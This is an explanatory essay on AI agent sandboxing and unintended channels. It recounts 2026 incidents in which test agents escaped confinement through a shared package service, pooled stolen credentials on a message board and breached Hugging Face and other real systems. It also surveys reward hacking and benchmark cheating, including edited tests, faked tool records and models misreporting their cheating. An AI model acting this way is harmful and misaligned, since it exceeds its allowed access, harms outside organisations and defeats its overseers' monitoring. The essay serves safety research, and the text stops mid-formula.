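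The experiment is good evidence of what the sandbox left readable, because a single success shows that the information was available. The researchers asked the agent for these facts, which made the environment part of its intended input, so the experiment is not evidence that agents seek out such facts unprompted. The researchers also tested only one agent, on one organisation's platform.

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) found a similar weakness in OpenClaw and five related agents, using more than 1,200 rounds of hostile prompts. Attempts to make the agents explore their surroundings were among the most successful. One category of these, reconnaissance, succeeded 71% of the time on OpenClaw and between 50% and 100% of the time on the others. These percentages are all multiples of one-fourteenth, so each agent may have faced as few as fourteen reconnaissance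 cases.

Many of AISI's tests need outside services that it doesn't control, and it was concerned that an agent could include such sensitive information in its requests to them, with or without a prompt injection. An agent might also use the information to recognise a test and behave differently, for example by deliberately performing badly. The agent in this experiment did infer that it was in a sandboxed evaluation. AISI warns that removing identifying details may not prevent this, because an empty environment can itself suggest a test.

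### Why useful sandboxes have openings

AISI could not have sealed its sandbox completely, because the agent had to reach a language model outside it. Lampson considered a rule of total isolation, which would stop a confined program from calling any other program, even to make a request to the operating system. He rejected it as "quite impractical". He proposed instead that any program a confined program calls must be either confined too or trusted, meaning that the customer believes it won't leak her data or help the confined program leak it. Every such trusted program becomes part of the sandbox's trusted base.

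Owners often make an opening in the sandbox so the agent can install software. If some of the invoices are scans, for example, the agent may need an extra package to read them. The owner could set up a package service that downloads packages for the agent from the public registries programmers use. The service has to accept requests from inside the sandbox and also connect to the internet. If a flaw let the agent choose what the service fetched, the agent would have the service's network access, much as it could use the backup program to read the payroll file. One of the incidents of 2026 involved a compromised package service. The packages are also outside data, and installing them can run code that strangers wrote.

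The owner may also want a cache, which stores downloaded packages so that later runs start faster. Lampson required a confined program to keep no memory between calls, since it could otherwise save one customer's data and give it to someone else later. *SeClaw* (2026), another system for testing agents, meets a version of this requirement by starting each run in a fresh container and destroying the container afterwards. A cache shared between runs can undo this, because one run can leave data there for another to pick up, which makes the cache a storage channel. Even if the agent can't write to the cache, it may infer from an unusually fast download that an earlier run needed the same package.

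The owner also needs logs to find out what the agent did, and a log is a legitimate channel out of the sandbox. If she has a second agent summarise the log, a supplier's injected line can reach that agent too. The log's accuracy depends on the program that writes it. In Claw-Eval, simulated services such as e-mail run outside the sandbox and record every request they receive, so the graders don't have to rely on the agent's account of its actions. But each service is another program outside the sandbox that accepts input from inside it.

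A second layer reduces the chance of an escape, but a second opening increases it, because a flaw in any one opening may be enough. If each of ten such programs had an independent 2% chance of containing a usable flaw, the chance that at least one did would be

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$$

A virtual machine still needs openings for data. According to the Edinburgh slides, people have to share data between virtual machines. The owner, for example, has to get twelve invoices in and a total out.

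Permitted data can also cause trouble once it is inside the sandbox. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five boundaries in an agent system, including those between the agent and its user, its tools and the actions it carries out. A sandbox mainly guards the last of these three, where the model's output turns into actions on a machine. It can stop a line injected into an invoice from causing a forbidden action, but it can't keep the line away from the model, because the owner wants the agent to read the invoice.

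## Unintended channels: the incidents of 2026

An *unintended channel* is a component that does its own job but also carries information its designers did not plan for. For example, the owner of the invoices might run two agents in separate sandboxes that get software from the same package service. One agent may be able to leave data there for the other.

Lampson classified channels by how information travels through them, whereas this definition depends on what the designers planned. The same component can therefore be an intended channel in one run and an unintended one in the next. For example, the agent's network connection is an intended channel if the owner lets the agent look up exchange rates online, but an unintended one if it still works when she believes she has switched it off.

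The incidents that companies and governments disclosed in 2026 involved three causes of such channels:

- A *shared service* deals with several sandboxes at once, or with both a sandbox and the internet, so information can pass between them.
- A *misconfigured network* has an open connection that the people running the system believe is closed.
- *Credentials left in public* are passwords or access keys that somebody published by mistake, for example in a dataset that anyone can download. A login system admits whoever presents a valid key. An agent that finds one has no permission from the account's owner, but it has the authority to read the account.

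The owner of the invoices can fix her own package service and network settings. She can't revoke a key that a stranger has published, so she would have to keep the agent from reaching either the key or the account it opens.

### OpenAI's package service

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. To measure what the agents could do, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August.

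Each run had its own container, with tools such as a command shell, a browser and a way to install packages. OpenAI controlled network access separately and intended some runs to have no internet access and others to browse within limits or install packages. It hosted its own copy of Artifactory, a commercial package service, so that containers could install packages without contacting a public registry. The runs in the Hugging Face incident had no direct internet access.

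This design relied on Artifactory only supplying packages. But OpenAI had given many runs the same Artifactory credentials, which let agents write files as well as fetch them. The first file that an agent wrote this way in OpenAI's timeline dates from 20 April. On 12 May, an agent in a training run couldn't reach a protein database file that its task required. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, so it left a note in Artifactory asking for it. The next day, other agents came across notes of this kind, and over time they added their own, using the package service as a message board.

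The agents did this without exploiting any flaw. Their credentials let them write files, and the notes were files, so the board was a storage channel in Lampson's sense. Separate credentials for each run, without write access, would have been closer to least privilege.

### Warnings before the breach

By 26 May, agents were using a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the board. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed internet access that the rules did not allow.

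On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

The agents then used Artifactory so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. When responders investigated the next day, they found signs of the administrator access. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and launched a rebuilt version with the exploited functions blocked. New runs no longer received the shared credentials. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

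According to OpenAI, the board's existence and significance were "not apparent" at that time to the leaders responsible for incident response, although responders had identified the board on 27 June. The repair fixed specific flaws, but separate runs still shared a service that could store text. On 8 July, agents started a new board by creating folders with messages in their names.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by Wijk and Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They found that Artifactory's cache helped the agents find one another by showing them what others had fetched. Even an agent that could only download packages would therefore have left traces for others to read, so removing write access might not have closed the channel completely.

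### The breach of 11 to 13 July

OpenAI's network controls worked where they applied. On 9 July, they blocked an agent's attempt to connect to the internet. The agent then got out through Artifactory, which acted as a confused deputy because it had the network access that the sandbox lacked.

The agents still needed a way into Hugging Face. On 10 July, one of them found fourteen Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to extend their access. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets and took full control of at least one production machine. They also obtained production credentials, four private code repositories, some rows of private datasets, and private files from another security benchmark, CyberGym.

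Schneier (2026) reports in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym, and that the only customer records they read were operational data about search queries. That fits with agents trying to cheat on a test in which many tasks were impossible. The count of customer content excludes the code repositories and production credentials because they belonged to Hugging Face itself.

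Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the new board between 8 and 13 July. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and most or all of the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

The board made one agent's discovery available to all the others. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents has an independent 0.1% chance of finding a usable credential. The chance that at least one finds it is

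$$1 - 0.999^{1200} \approx 70\%$$

About one agent would be expected to have a credential if the sandboxes were properly separated, but all 1,200 could have it if they shared a board. Assessing the safety of one run at a time would not reveal this difference. Wijk and colleagues likewise concluded that the agents reached several milestones that none would have been likely to reach alone.

The service also preserved information between runs. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's cache, and used them to regain administrator access. Giving every run a fresh container did not prevent this, because the information was stored in the service. Lampson's requirement that a confined program keep no memory between calls would have ruled out this reuse.

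The counts of agents and messages are better supported than the accounts of what the agents were thinking. Wijk and colleagues traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to their senders and estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. But they had six days at OpenAI, which supplied the data, set the dates they could cover, and could redact non-public information, though they took no payment for the assessment. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although it was one of the models under investigation and they caught it making errors. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool-call records that the agents had faked in small tests of ways to mislead the scorer.

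### When each company understood

Hugging Face noticed the breach first, when its AI-assisted monitoring linked several suspicious signals. The company's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system. The company did not yet know which model the attacker was using, but thought it might be either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open model that anyone could run.

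On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory, but nothing yet linked it to Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its response, and that its investigation had turned up OpenAI's Artifactory address. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, eight days after the breach ended.

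### Networks that people believed were closed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a simpler failure. Anthropic gave its Claude models fictional hacking challenges run with an outside testing firm, Irregular. The prompt told the models they had no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models therefore did not have to break out of anything to reach the internet.

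In the most serious incident, the fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website's domain. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the simulated target and attacked the real company instead. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data.

In another challenge, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on fifteen real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which installed new packages to check them for malware. The model obtained the company's credentials. Anthropic believes the scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. In the remaining incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded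 that the target was real.

The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic did not find any of the three until late July, in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

In a similar case, Meta confirmed in August that a model had breached another company during a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. A misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access, and it exploited a flaw in a third-party service and changed the company's internal systems. Meta has not named the company or said what changed. Google also traced its incident to a misconfigured test environment with an open internet connection. Irregular was involved in both Anthropic's and Meta's cases, so the two may not be independent evidence of how often networks are left open.

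A network can also leak when its settings are correct. Smalley (2026) reported on 13 October, in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, that the security startup AIR had found a flaw in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox, a widely used product for running code in isolation. The flaw could let an agent send data to unapproved destinations. AIR's researchers demonstrated the leak themselves, so their work is evidence that the channel existed but not that agents had used it.

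### Agents with permission to use the internet

The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave its agents internet access. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute had also switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, and the agents did not break out of their sandboxes. The network was therefore an intended channel, but the institute had assumed that agents would use it only for the challenge they were given.

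On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's research systems. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Its investigators then found 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. The activity had begun on 25 July, according to AISI's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes. The paper describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known real-world harm.

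The actions included sending malicious files to real people and planting hidden instructions to manipulate AI coding systems. Agents also left accounts and materials that later agents could reuse, which would make outside websites a storage channel between runs. Seven models took part, but 17 of the 19 actions came from Claude Mythos 5 and the other two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The Australian case began with a research task, not a cyber test. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* reports that an OpenAI agent was researching public healthcare spending on 18 June when it was blocked from information it was looking for. It broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and accessed three other government systems. The statistics portal holds aggregate figures and is separate from the systems that store individual claims and payments. Australia's prime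 minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". OpenAI took almost three months to notify the government.

The task was to find public information, so the agent had a legitimate reason to visit government websites. Whoever set the task probably assumed that the agent would abandon a line of research after a refusal. That assumption was risky because, in an agent loop, a refusal is one more result for the model to work with.

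| Case | Intended boundary | Assumption that failed | What the agents reached | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Packages through Artifactory, with no direct internet access or contact between runs | Artifactory would only supply packages | Private code, production credentials, private dataset rows and benchmark files | Hugging Face detected the breach, and OpenAI later identified its agents |
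| Anthropic | No internet access | The test machines were offline | Credentials and several hundred rows of production data | Anthropic reviewed old runs after OpenAI's disclosure |
| AISI | Internet access for the assigned challenge only | Agents would keep to the challenge | Real people and organisations, in attempts that failed | AISI's security team noticed unusual transfers |
| Meta, as reported by Tom's Guide | A test without internet access | Irregular had configured the network correctly | One company's internal systems, which the model changed | The Information reported it and Meta confirmed it |
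| Google, as reported by Tom's Guide | A test without internet access | The test environment was offline | Real computer systems | Google acknowledged it |
| Medicare portal, as reported by Live Science | Public information on health spending | The agent would stop when a site blocked it | Aggregate statistics and three other government systems | OpenAI notified the government almost three months later |

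### How often agents use such channels

A single incident refutes the claim that a particular sandbox had no way out. Estimating how often agents find and use unintended channels is much harder, because it requires counting the runs in which they did not.

Two of the organisations published such a count. Anthropic found its three incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about one run in 23,500. At AISI, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. AISI's rate is almost 2,000 times Anthropic's, but the two organisations counted different things. AISI gave agents internet access on purpose and included failed attempts in its count. Anthropic counted runs in which an agent gained access to a real organisation's systems, out of all the runs in which Claude *could* have obtained internet access. If only a small share of those runs had an open connection, the rate among connected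 runs would be much higher.

Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were at most about 6% of them. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. Because the agents on the board were influencing one another, the 700 attackers are statistically closer to one event than to 700 independent ones.

None of these figures gives a rate for ordinary use. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were all running cyber tests without the usual safeguards, and the tasks called for attacking computer systems. An agent totalling invoices has much less reason to look for a way into someone else's server. The Medicare case shows that the problem also occurs outside cyber tests, but nobody can estimate a rate from it without knowing how many similar research tasks ended without incident.

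The known cases are also only those that somebody noticed and disclosed. OpenAI said on 25 September that it had notified dozens of outside parties whom its models might have affected, and later put the number at more than 100 organisations. Its review was still under way and it expected to notify more, so the total partly reflects how far the review had got. Tom's Guide reports that some agents had used public wiki pages as message boards.

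Much of the evidence comes from the companies whose systems failed. Anthropic, for example, describes its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour departs from what people intend. The open network supports that reading, but Anthropic also acknowledges that Opus 4.7 kept attacking after recognising that the target was real. In the OpenAI case, Hugging Face's records provide a partial outside check. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, nor did they set out to confirm it. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine what caused such incidents and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the causes, work it says could take weeks or months.

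## Whether models keep to the limits they are told

In some of the 2026 incidents, the only safeguard for other people's systems was the expectation that an agent would stick to its task. The owner of the invoices relies on the same expectation if she tells her agent to use only the invoice folder but leaves the payroll file readable.

The agent might open the payroll file anyway for several reasons. It might misunderstand the limit, for example by taking "the invoice folder" to include everything stored beside it. A dishonest supplier might use a prompt injection to get it to open the file. Or it might understand the limit and cross it to finish the task. Suppose a stain on the payroll bureau's invoice hides the amount and leaves only the words "fee at 2% of monthly wages". The agent opens the payroll file, finds wages of £92,000 and adds a fee of £1,840. The total is correct, so the answer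 gives the owner no reason to suspect anything.

These failures need different repairs, but they can leave identical records of which files the agent opened. AISI ran into this problem when it asked models about their own rule-breaking. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models often described a forbidden action as allowed, which may have been a real misunderstanding. AISI therefore defines cheating as taking an action that is out of scope or against the rules to reach a goal by a shortcut that the task should not permit, whether or not the model intends to deceive.

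### How reward can teach a model to use outside data

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the outputs from high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader checks only the final answer, it does not penalize the agent for using outside data. Using outside data to earn the reward is a form of *reward hacking*, which means earning a task's reward in a way its designers did not intend.

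How strongly training favours that route depends on how well the intended one works. Let $q$ be the share of runs that use outside data, $s_o$ their success rate, and $s_i$ the success rate of runs that keep to the intended input. The share of rewarded runs that used outside data is then

$$\frac{q\,s_o}{q\,s_o + (1-q)\,s_i}$$

Suppose 1% of runs use outside data and 60% of those succeed. If half of the other runs also succeed, outside data accounts for only about 1.2% of the rewarded runs. But if the task can't be solved from its intended input, $s_i$ is zero and the share is 100%. Training algorithms differ in how they turn scores into changes to the model, but on such a task they can reinforce only successes that used outside data.

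On 8 May 2026, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent it was training an impossible task. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet using several linked files, but it could not open them because its sandbox blocked the internet. After searching for a solution for a long time, it tried to reach the internet through the package service. The attempt failed, so the case is evidence that a blocked task can lead an agent to look for a way out of its sandbox, but it does not show what happens when an agent finds one.

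In another training task, an agent did earn a reward this way. It had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it could send test inputs to the hidden program and check whether its own outputs matched. The agent used a flaw in this setup to gain access to the hidden program and copied it into its answer, and the grader rewarded the copy. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agent asked in its written reasoning whether this was allowed, and continued: "We just need solve. Fine." This is hard to explain as a misunderstanding, because the agent raised the question itself and went ahead without an answer.

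A third agent had to publish a post showing a particular update time on a test website whose interface had no way to set one. It took administrator control of its machine, changed the time and received the reward.

OpenAI points out that people often want an intelligent agent to find shortcuts, which makes it hard for developers to decide which ones to penalise during training. The owner, for example, would be pleased if her agent found the total already printed on a summary sheet in the invoice folder.

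### What changed during training

After the July breach, OpenAI used automated monitors to search the reasoning and actions recorded in earlier training runs. In one run that contributed to the model behind most of the breach, the rate of out-of-bounds probing rose as training went on. This probing consisted mainly of searching for hidden files or evaluation code, inspecting network and system settings, and testing the limits of the tools provided.

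We would expect this rise if rewards had reinforced the behaviour, but it could have other causes. A model that gets better at exploring its surroundings in general will probe more, and a model that is given more broken tasks late in training may do so too. OpenAI picked this run because of what the model later did, so other runs may look different.

An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, gives more direct evidence. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, wanted to know whether a model acts on what it thinks its grader rewards when somebody else wants the opposite. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, graders reward a feature $f$, such as a certain coding style, while OpenAI's leadership prefers its opposite,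 $\neg f$. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The researchers then measured how often each copy's code had the feature:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $G$ is the grader's preference and $D$ is the leadership's. The gap would be near zero for a model that ignored both and 100 percentage points for one that always followed the grader. A second comparison replaced the leadership with the user.

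The gap grew between early and late versions of a model that OpenAI was training for capability, before any safety training. The gap stayed small when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities. The researchers also checked the measure on a model that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. That model's gap on one coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

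One of their tests closely resembles the owner's instruction. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then faced a task it could complete only with that tool. Beliefs about what the grader rewarded had much more effect on whether the late version kept its promise than on whether the early version did. These were unfinished versions from a single training run, so the result doesn't show how often released models would break such a promise. But it suggests that good behaviour in a test can be a poor guide to what a model will do when it believes something else earns the reward.

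Beliefs about the grader also seem to have prolonged the July breach. Most of the agents had already worked out the correct answer to their test from public code. They concluded from a paper about the test that the grader would also check how they had found the answer, and many kept attacking Hugging Face for that reason. OpenAI says its own grader did not check this, so continuing the attack could not have raised their scores.

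### Tasks that nobody could solve

The agents in July were taking a test of 898 tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, or 22%, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

Part of this difference is unsurprising, since an agent that solves its task quickly has little reason to ask for help. Some of the 198 tasks may also be very hard rather than impossible. But the figure still helps locate problems that an average over all 898 tasks would hide.

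OpenAI also found that participation in the board varied with reasoning effort, which is how much reasoning a model may write while working. The agents rarely gave up, and those allowed to reason more could be more likely to find the board and join in. Longer runs may just give an agent more chances to leave its bounds, even if its disposition stays the same. An agent with a constant 0.1% chance of leaving its bounds at each step would do so in about 10% of runs of 100 steps and 63% of runs of 1,000 steps. Whichever explanation is right, a developer who tests only short runs could miss most of the problem.

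Researchers can study the effect of impossible tasks more cleanly by building them on purpose. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the automatic tests for programming tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. For example, the instructions might imply that a function should return 2, while the altered test required 3. The researchers told the agents to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone. An agent could pass only by cheating, so the pass rate measured how often agents cheated.

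GPT-5, a leading model at the time, cheated on 76% of one set of tasks based on real software projects, but on only 2.9% of a set of shorter, self-contained problems. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the output needed to pass it. Unlike opening the payroll file, these methods don't rely on outside data, but they do break a stated limit to finish a task.

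### Answers in version histories and on the web

Coding benchmarks provide evidence about access to outside data. Many of them give an agent a copy of a real software project from when it had a known bug, and ask the agent to fix the bug. The project's version history records every change its programmers made. If the benchmark's designers leave later changes in the copy's history, the agent can look up how people fixed the bug.

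*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) traces one such run. The bug description suggested that the project had once worked correctly, so before editing anything, the agent searched the project's history for the original fix. It found a change that matched the real repair. Its own patch followed that change almost line for line and passed every test, and its final message mentioned "the fix pattern used before".

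Reading a project's history is a normal way for programmers to investigate a bug, and researchers disagree about what counts as cheating. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) accepts routine browsing of the whole history, even if later changes turn up in it, but counts a deliberate search for the later fix as cheating. It treats recovering deleted changes from the project's raw storage as more serious. *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) counts listing the whole history as cheating in itself. The two papers also disagree about memory. *Coding or Cheating?* considers it honest for a model to reproduce a fix it saw in training, whereas *Shortcutting the Fix* instructs its reviewers to look for attempts to do so. Published rates of cheating can differ because of these definitions alone.

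Deleting the later history and rerunning the test avoids the argument about intent. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) did this with the widely used SWE-Bench-Pro benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 57.45% to 50.58% of tasks solved, GPT-5.4 lost 3.32 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.66. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) made the same change to another benchmark, with 300 tasks and eight models. None of the eight scored higher, and Claude Opus 4.7 fell by 8 percentage points, or 24 tasks. Random variation between runs could explain the smaller drops, but probably not why all the reported changes go in the same direction.

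Agents that search the web can also come across answers without looking for them. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of exposure. The search results may reveal that a question comes from a particular benchmark, a page may contain the passage the question is based on, or a page may contain both the question and its answer. Any of these can inflate a score, even if the agent never tried to exceed its limits.

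### Cheating rates in government tests

Hamin and Edelman, writing in November 2025 for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used a language model to search the centre's past test records for successful cheating, and people checked every successful case it reported. Hamin and Edelman distinguish *solution contamination*, where a model obtains information that reveals the answer, from *grader gaming*, where it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task.

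Solution contamination was rare. Models found answers online in 0.3% of runs on a set of hacking challenges, and looked up newer versions of the code in 0.1% of runs on a coding benchmark. The highest rate in the study, 4.8%, was for grader gaming, in which models crashed a server by flooding it with data instead of exploiting the intended flaw. These figures are lower bounds, and CAISI notes that failed attempts to solve tasks in unintended ways were much more common.

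CAISI allowed internet access in the coding tests so that agents could install software, but some agents also used it to look up newer code. In its *Background* to the study, CAISI explains that it counts such cases as cheating even when no explicit rule forbade them, because they spoil the measurement whatever the model understood. The study is therefore better evidence about the reliability of test scores than about models' willingness to disobey.

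AISI counted attempts to cheat, including failed ones, in cybersecurity tests with a stated scope and rules. It did not prompt any model to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for the five models: 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. More capable models did not consistently cheat more. AISI concludes that the details of training, including training in good behaviour, matter as well as raw capability.

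AISI also set an impossible task by accident when it misconfigured a test. In that test, one model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt caused no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning did not always reveal the cheating either. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because it decides when to reason in writing. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases.

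Frequent cheating can make a test almost meaningless. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if its cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.4 cheated slightly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a model's rank may depend on the tasks, the wording of the rules and the monitor.

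### What instructions change

The strongest evidence that instructions work comes from OpenAI. The agents in the July breach had only short, generic instructions. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model compromises computer systems outside its task while attempting the same hacking challenges. When the model ran with the software and standing instructions from OpenAI's commercial products, the rate could drop to less than 1% of the baseline.

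If this result holds up, the effect is large and is evidence against the view that training has left these models unable to respect a limit. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary. It changed the software and the instructions together, so nobody can tell how much the instructions contributed. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the result to the Codex harness in one passage and to the ChatGPT harness in another. The test also covers only attacks on outside systems, and an agent that never attacks anything might still read a file it was told to leave alone.

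*ImpossibleBench* tested the effect of wording alone. A loose prompt told GPT-5 to implement the function, pass all the tests and not modify them. A strict prompt dropped the demand to pass and told the model to stop and explain if a test contradicted the instructions. On the short problems, the strict prompt cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%, almost the hundredfold drop that OpenAI reports. With the same prompt, o3, an earlier OpenAI model, still cheated 33% of the time. On tasks from real software projects, similar changes in wording cut the rate only from 66% to 54% for GPT-5 and from 55% to 50% for Claude Opus 4.1. A prompt that works well on simple tasks may therefore do little on complicated ones.

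Giving agents an acceptable way to stop helped more. Zhong and colleagues let them submit a phrase that flagged the task for a person and ended the run. GPT-5's cheating on the software projects fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. OpenAI similarly plans to train models with graders that reward them for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The owner could take a similar approach today by telling her agent to leave an unreadable invoice out of the total and report it.

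Instructions can also lead agents to outside data. In the SWE-Bench-Pro experiment, researchers told two smaller models to inspect the project's history, and the models did so. The later history contained the answers. With it available, one model scored 17 percentage points higher than without it, and the other scored 21 points higher.

Changing the environment worked more reliably than changing the prompt. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell to nearly zero, although the agents also did worse on ordinary tasks. The research group Epoch AI takes a similar approach when running a coding benchmark, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified*. It switches off the network and deletes the later history before the agent starts, so the score doesn't depend on the agent refraining from using them.

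### When a low rate is enough

If agents left their bounds in 10% of runs, close to the average of AISI's five models, they would do so in 100,000 of every million runs. A hundredfold reduction would leave 1,000 such runs, or nearly three a day if the million were spread over a year. The 10% is only an illustration, since it comes from hacking tests and counts attempts. If the rate in ordinary office work were 0.1%, the same reduction would leave ten such runs in a million.

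A company that serves a million runs faces different odds from a person who starts a few hundred. At a rate of 0.1%, an owner who runs her agent 250 times a year has about a 22% chance of at least one crossing ($1 - 0.999^{250}$). She can accept that risk if the worst result is that the agent reads a price list it didn't need. If one crossing could expose every employee's bank details, she may not want to accept it, and the company may not want to accept even ten crossings in a million runs.

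The average can also mislead her about a particular run. Suppose 1% of tasks are impossible as set, and agents cross their limits in 10% of those and never in the others. The overall rate is then 0.1%, but when she supplies a stained invoice that makes the task impossible, the relevant rate is 10%.

Low rates also take many runs to confirm. If 300 clean runs make a rate above 1% unlikely, ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 clean runs, and ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million. The measured rate will be too low if testers miss violations. On the more complicated tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, automated monitors caught only 42% to 65% of the cheating. If monitors like these found a rate of 0.1%, the true rate would be roughly 0.15% to 0.24%.

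## Unintended sensors and what permitted data reveals

Blocking an AI system from the payroll file does not stop it from picking up salaries that somebody reads aloud, and parts of a laptop other than the microphone may also respond to sound.

In this section, *sensor* means any part of a system whose state varies with the outside world and affects the system's behaviour. Engineers usually use the word only for parts installed to measure something, but a definition by function is more useful here. Under this definition, a system can have a sensor nobody installed.

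*Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021), a survey of attacks, describes researchers who used a hard disk drive to receive sound. Speech may shake the disk in any computer that has one, but the disk is a sensor of speech only when a program measures the shaking and acts on it. The hardware is the same with or without that program, so nobody can list a system's sensors just by inspecting its parts.

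A sensor also does not have to be useful. For example, the weather can affect an agent's answer without helping anyone. On a hot afternoon, the owner's laptop may slow its processor to avoid overheating, so that a command that usually finishes in 50 seconds exceeds the agent's one-minute limit and fails.

### The evolved radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes circuits that picked up radio signals although nobody had designed them to. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output voltage rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. Large capacitors are hard to build into a chip, so Layzell tried to do without them.

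He built a board on which electronic switches could connect ten transistors in a huge number of ways. A computer set all the switches in less than a thousandth of a second. It chose the settings with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. Each candidate was a string of numbers specifying the switch settings. The computer built the candidate on the board, measured its output and scored it. It then bred the next generation by combining and randomly altering strings, favouring those that had scored well. The procedure did not specify how a good circuit should work.

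The score for a circuit with output frequency above 60 Hz was

$$a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\bigl(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\bigr)$$

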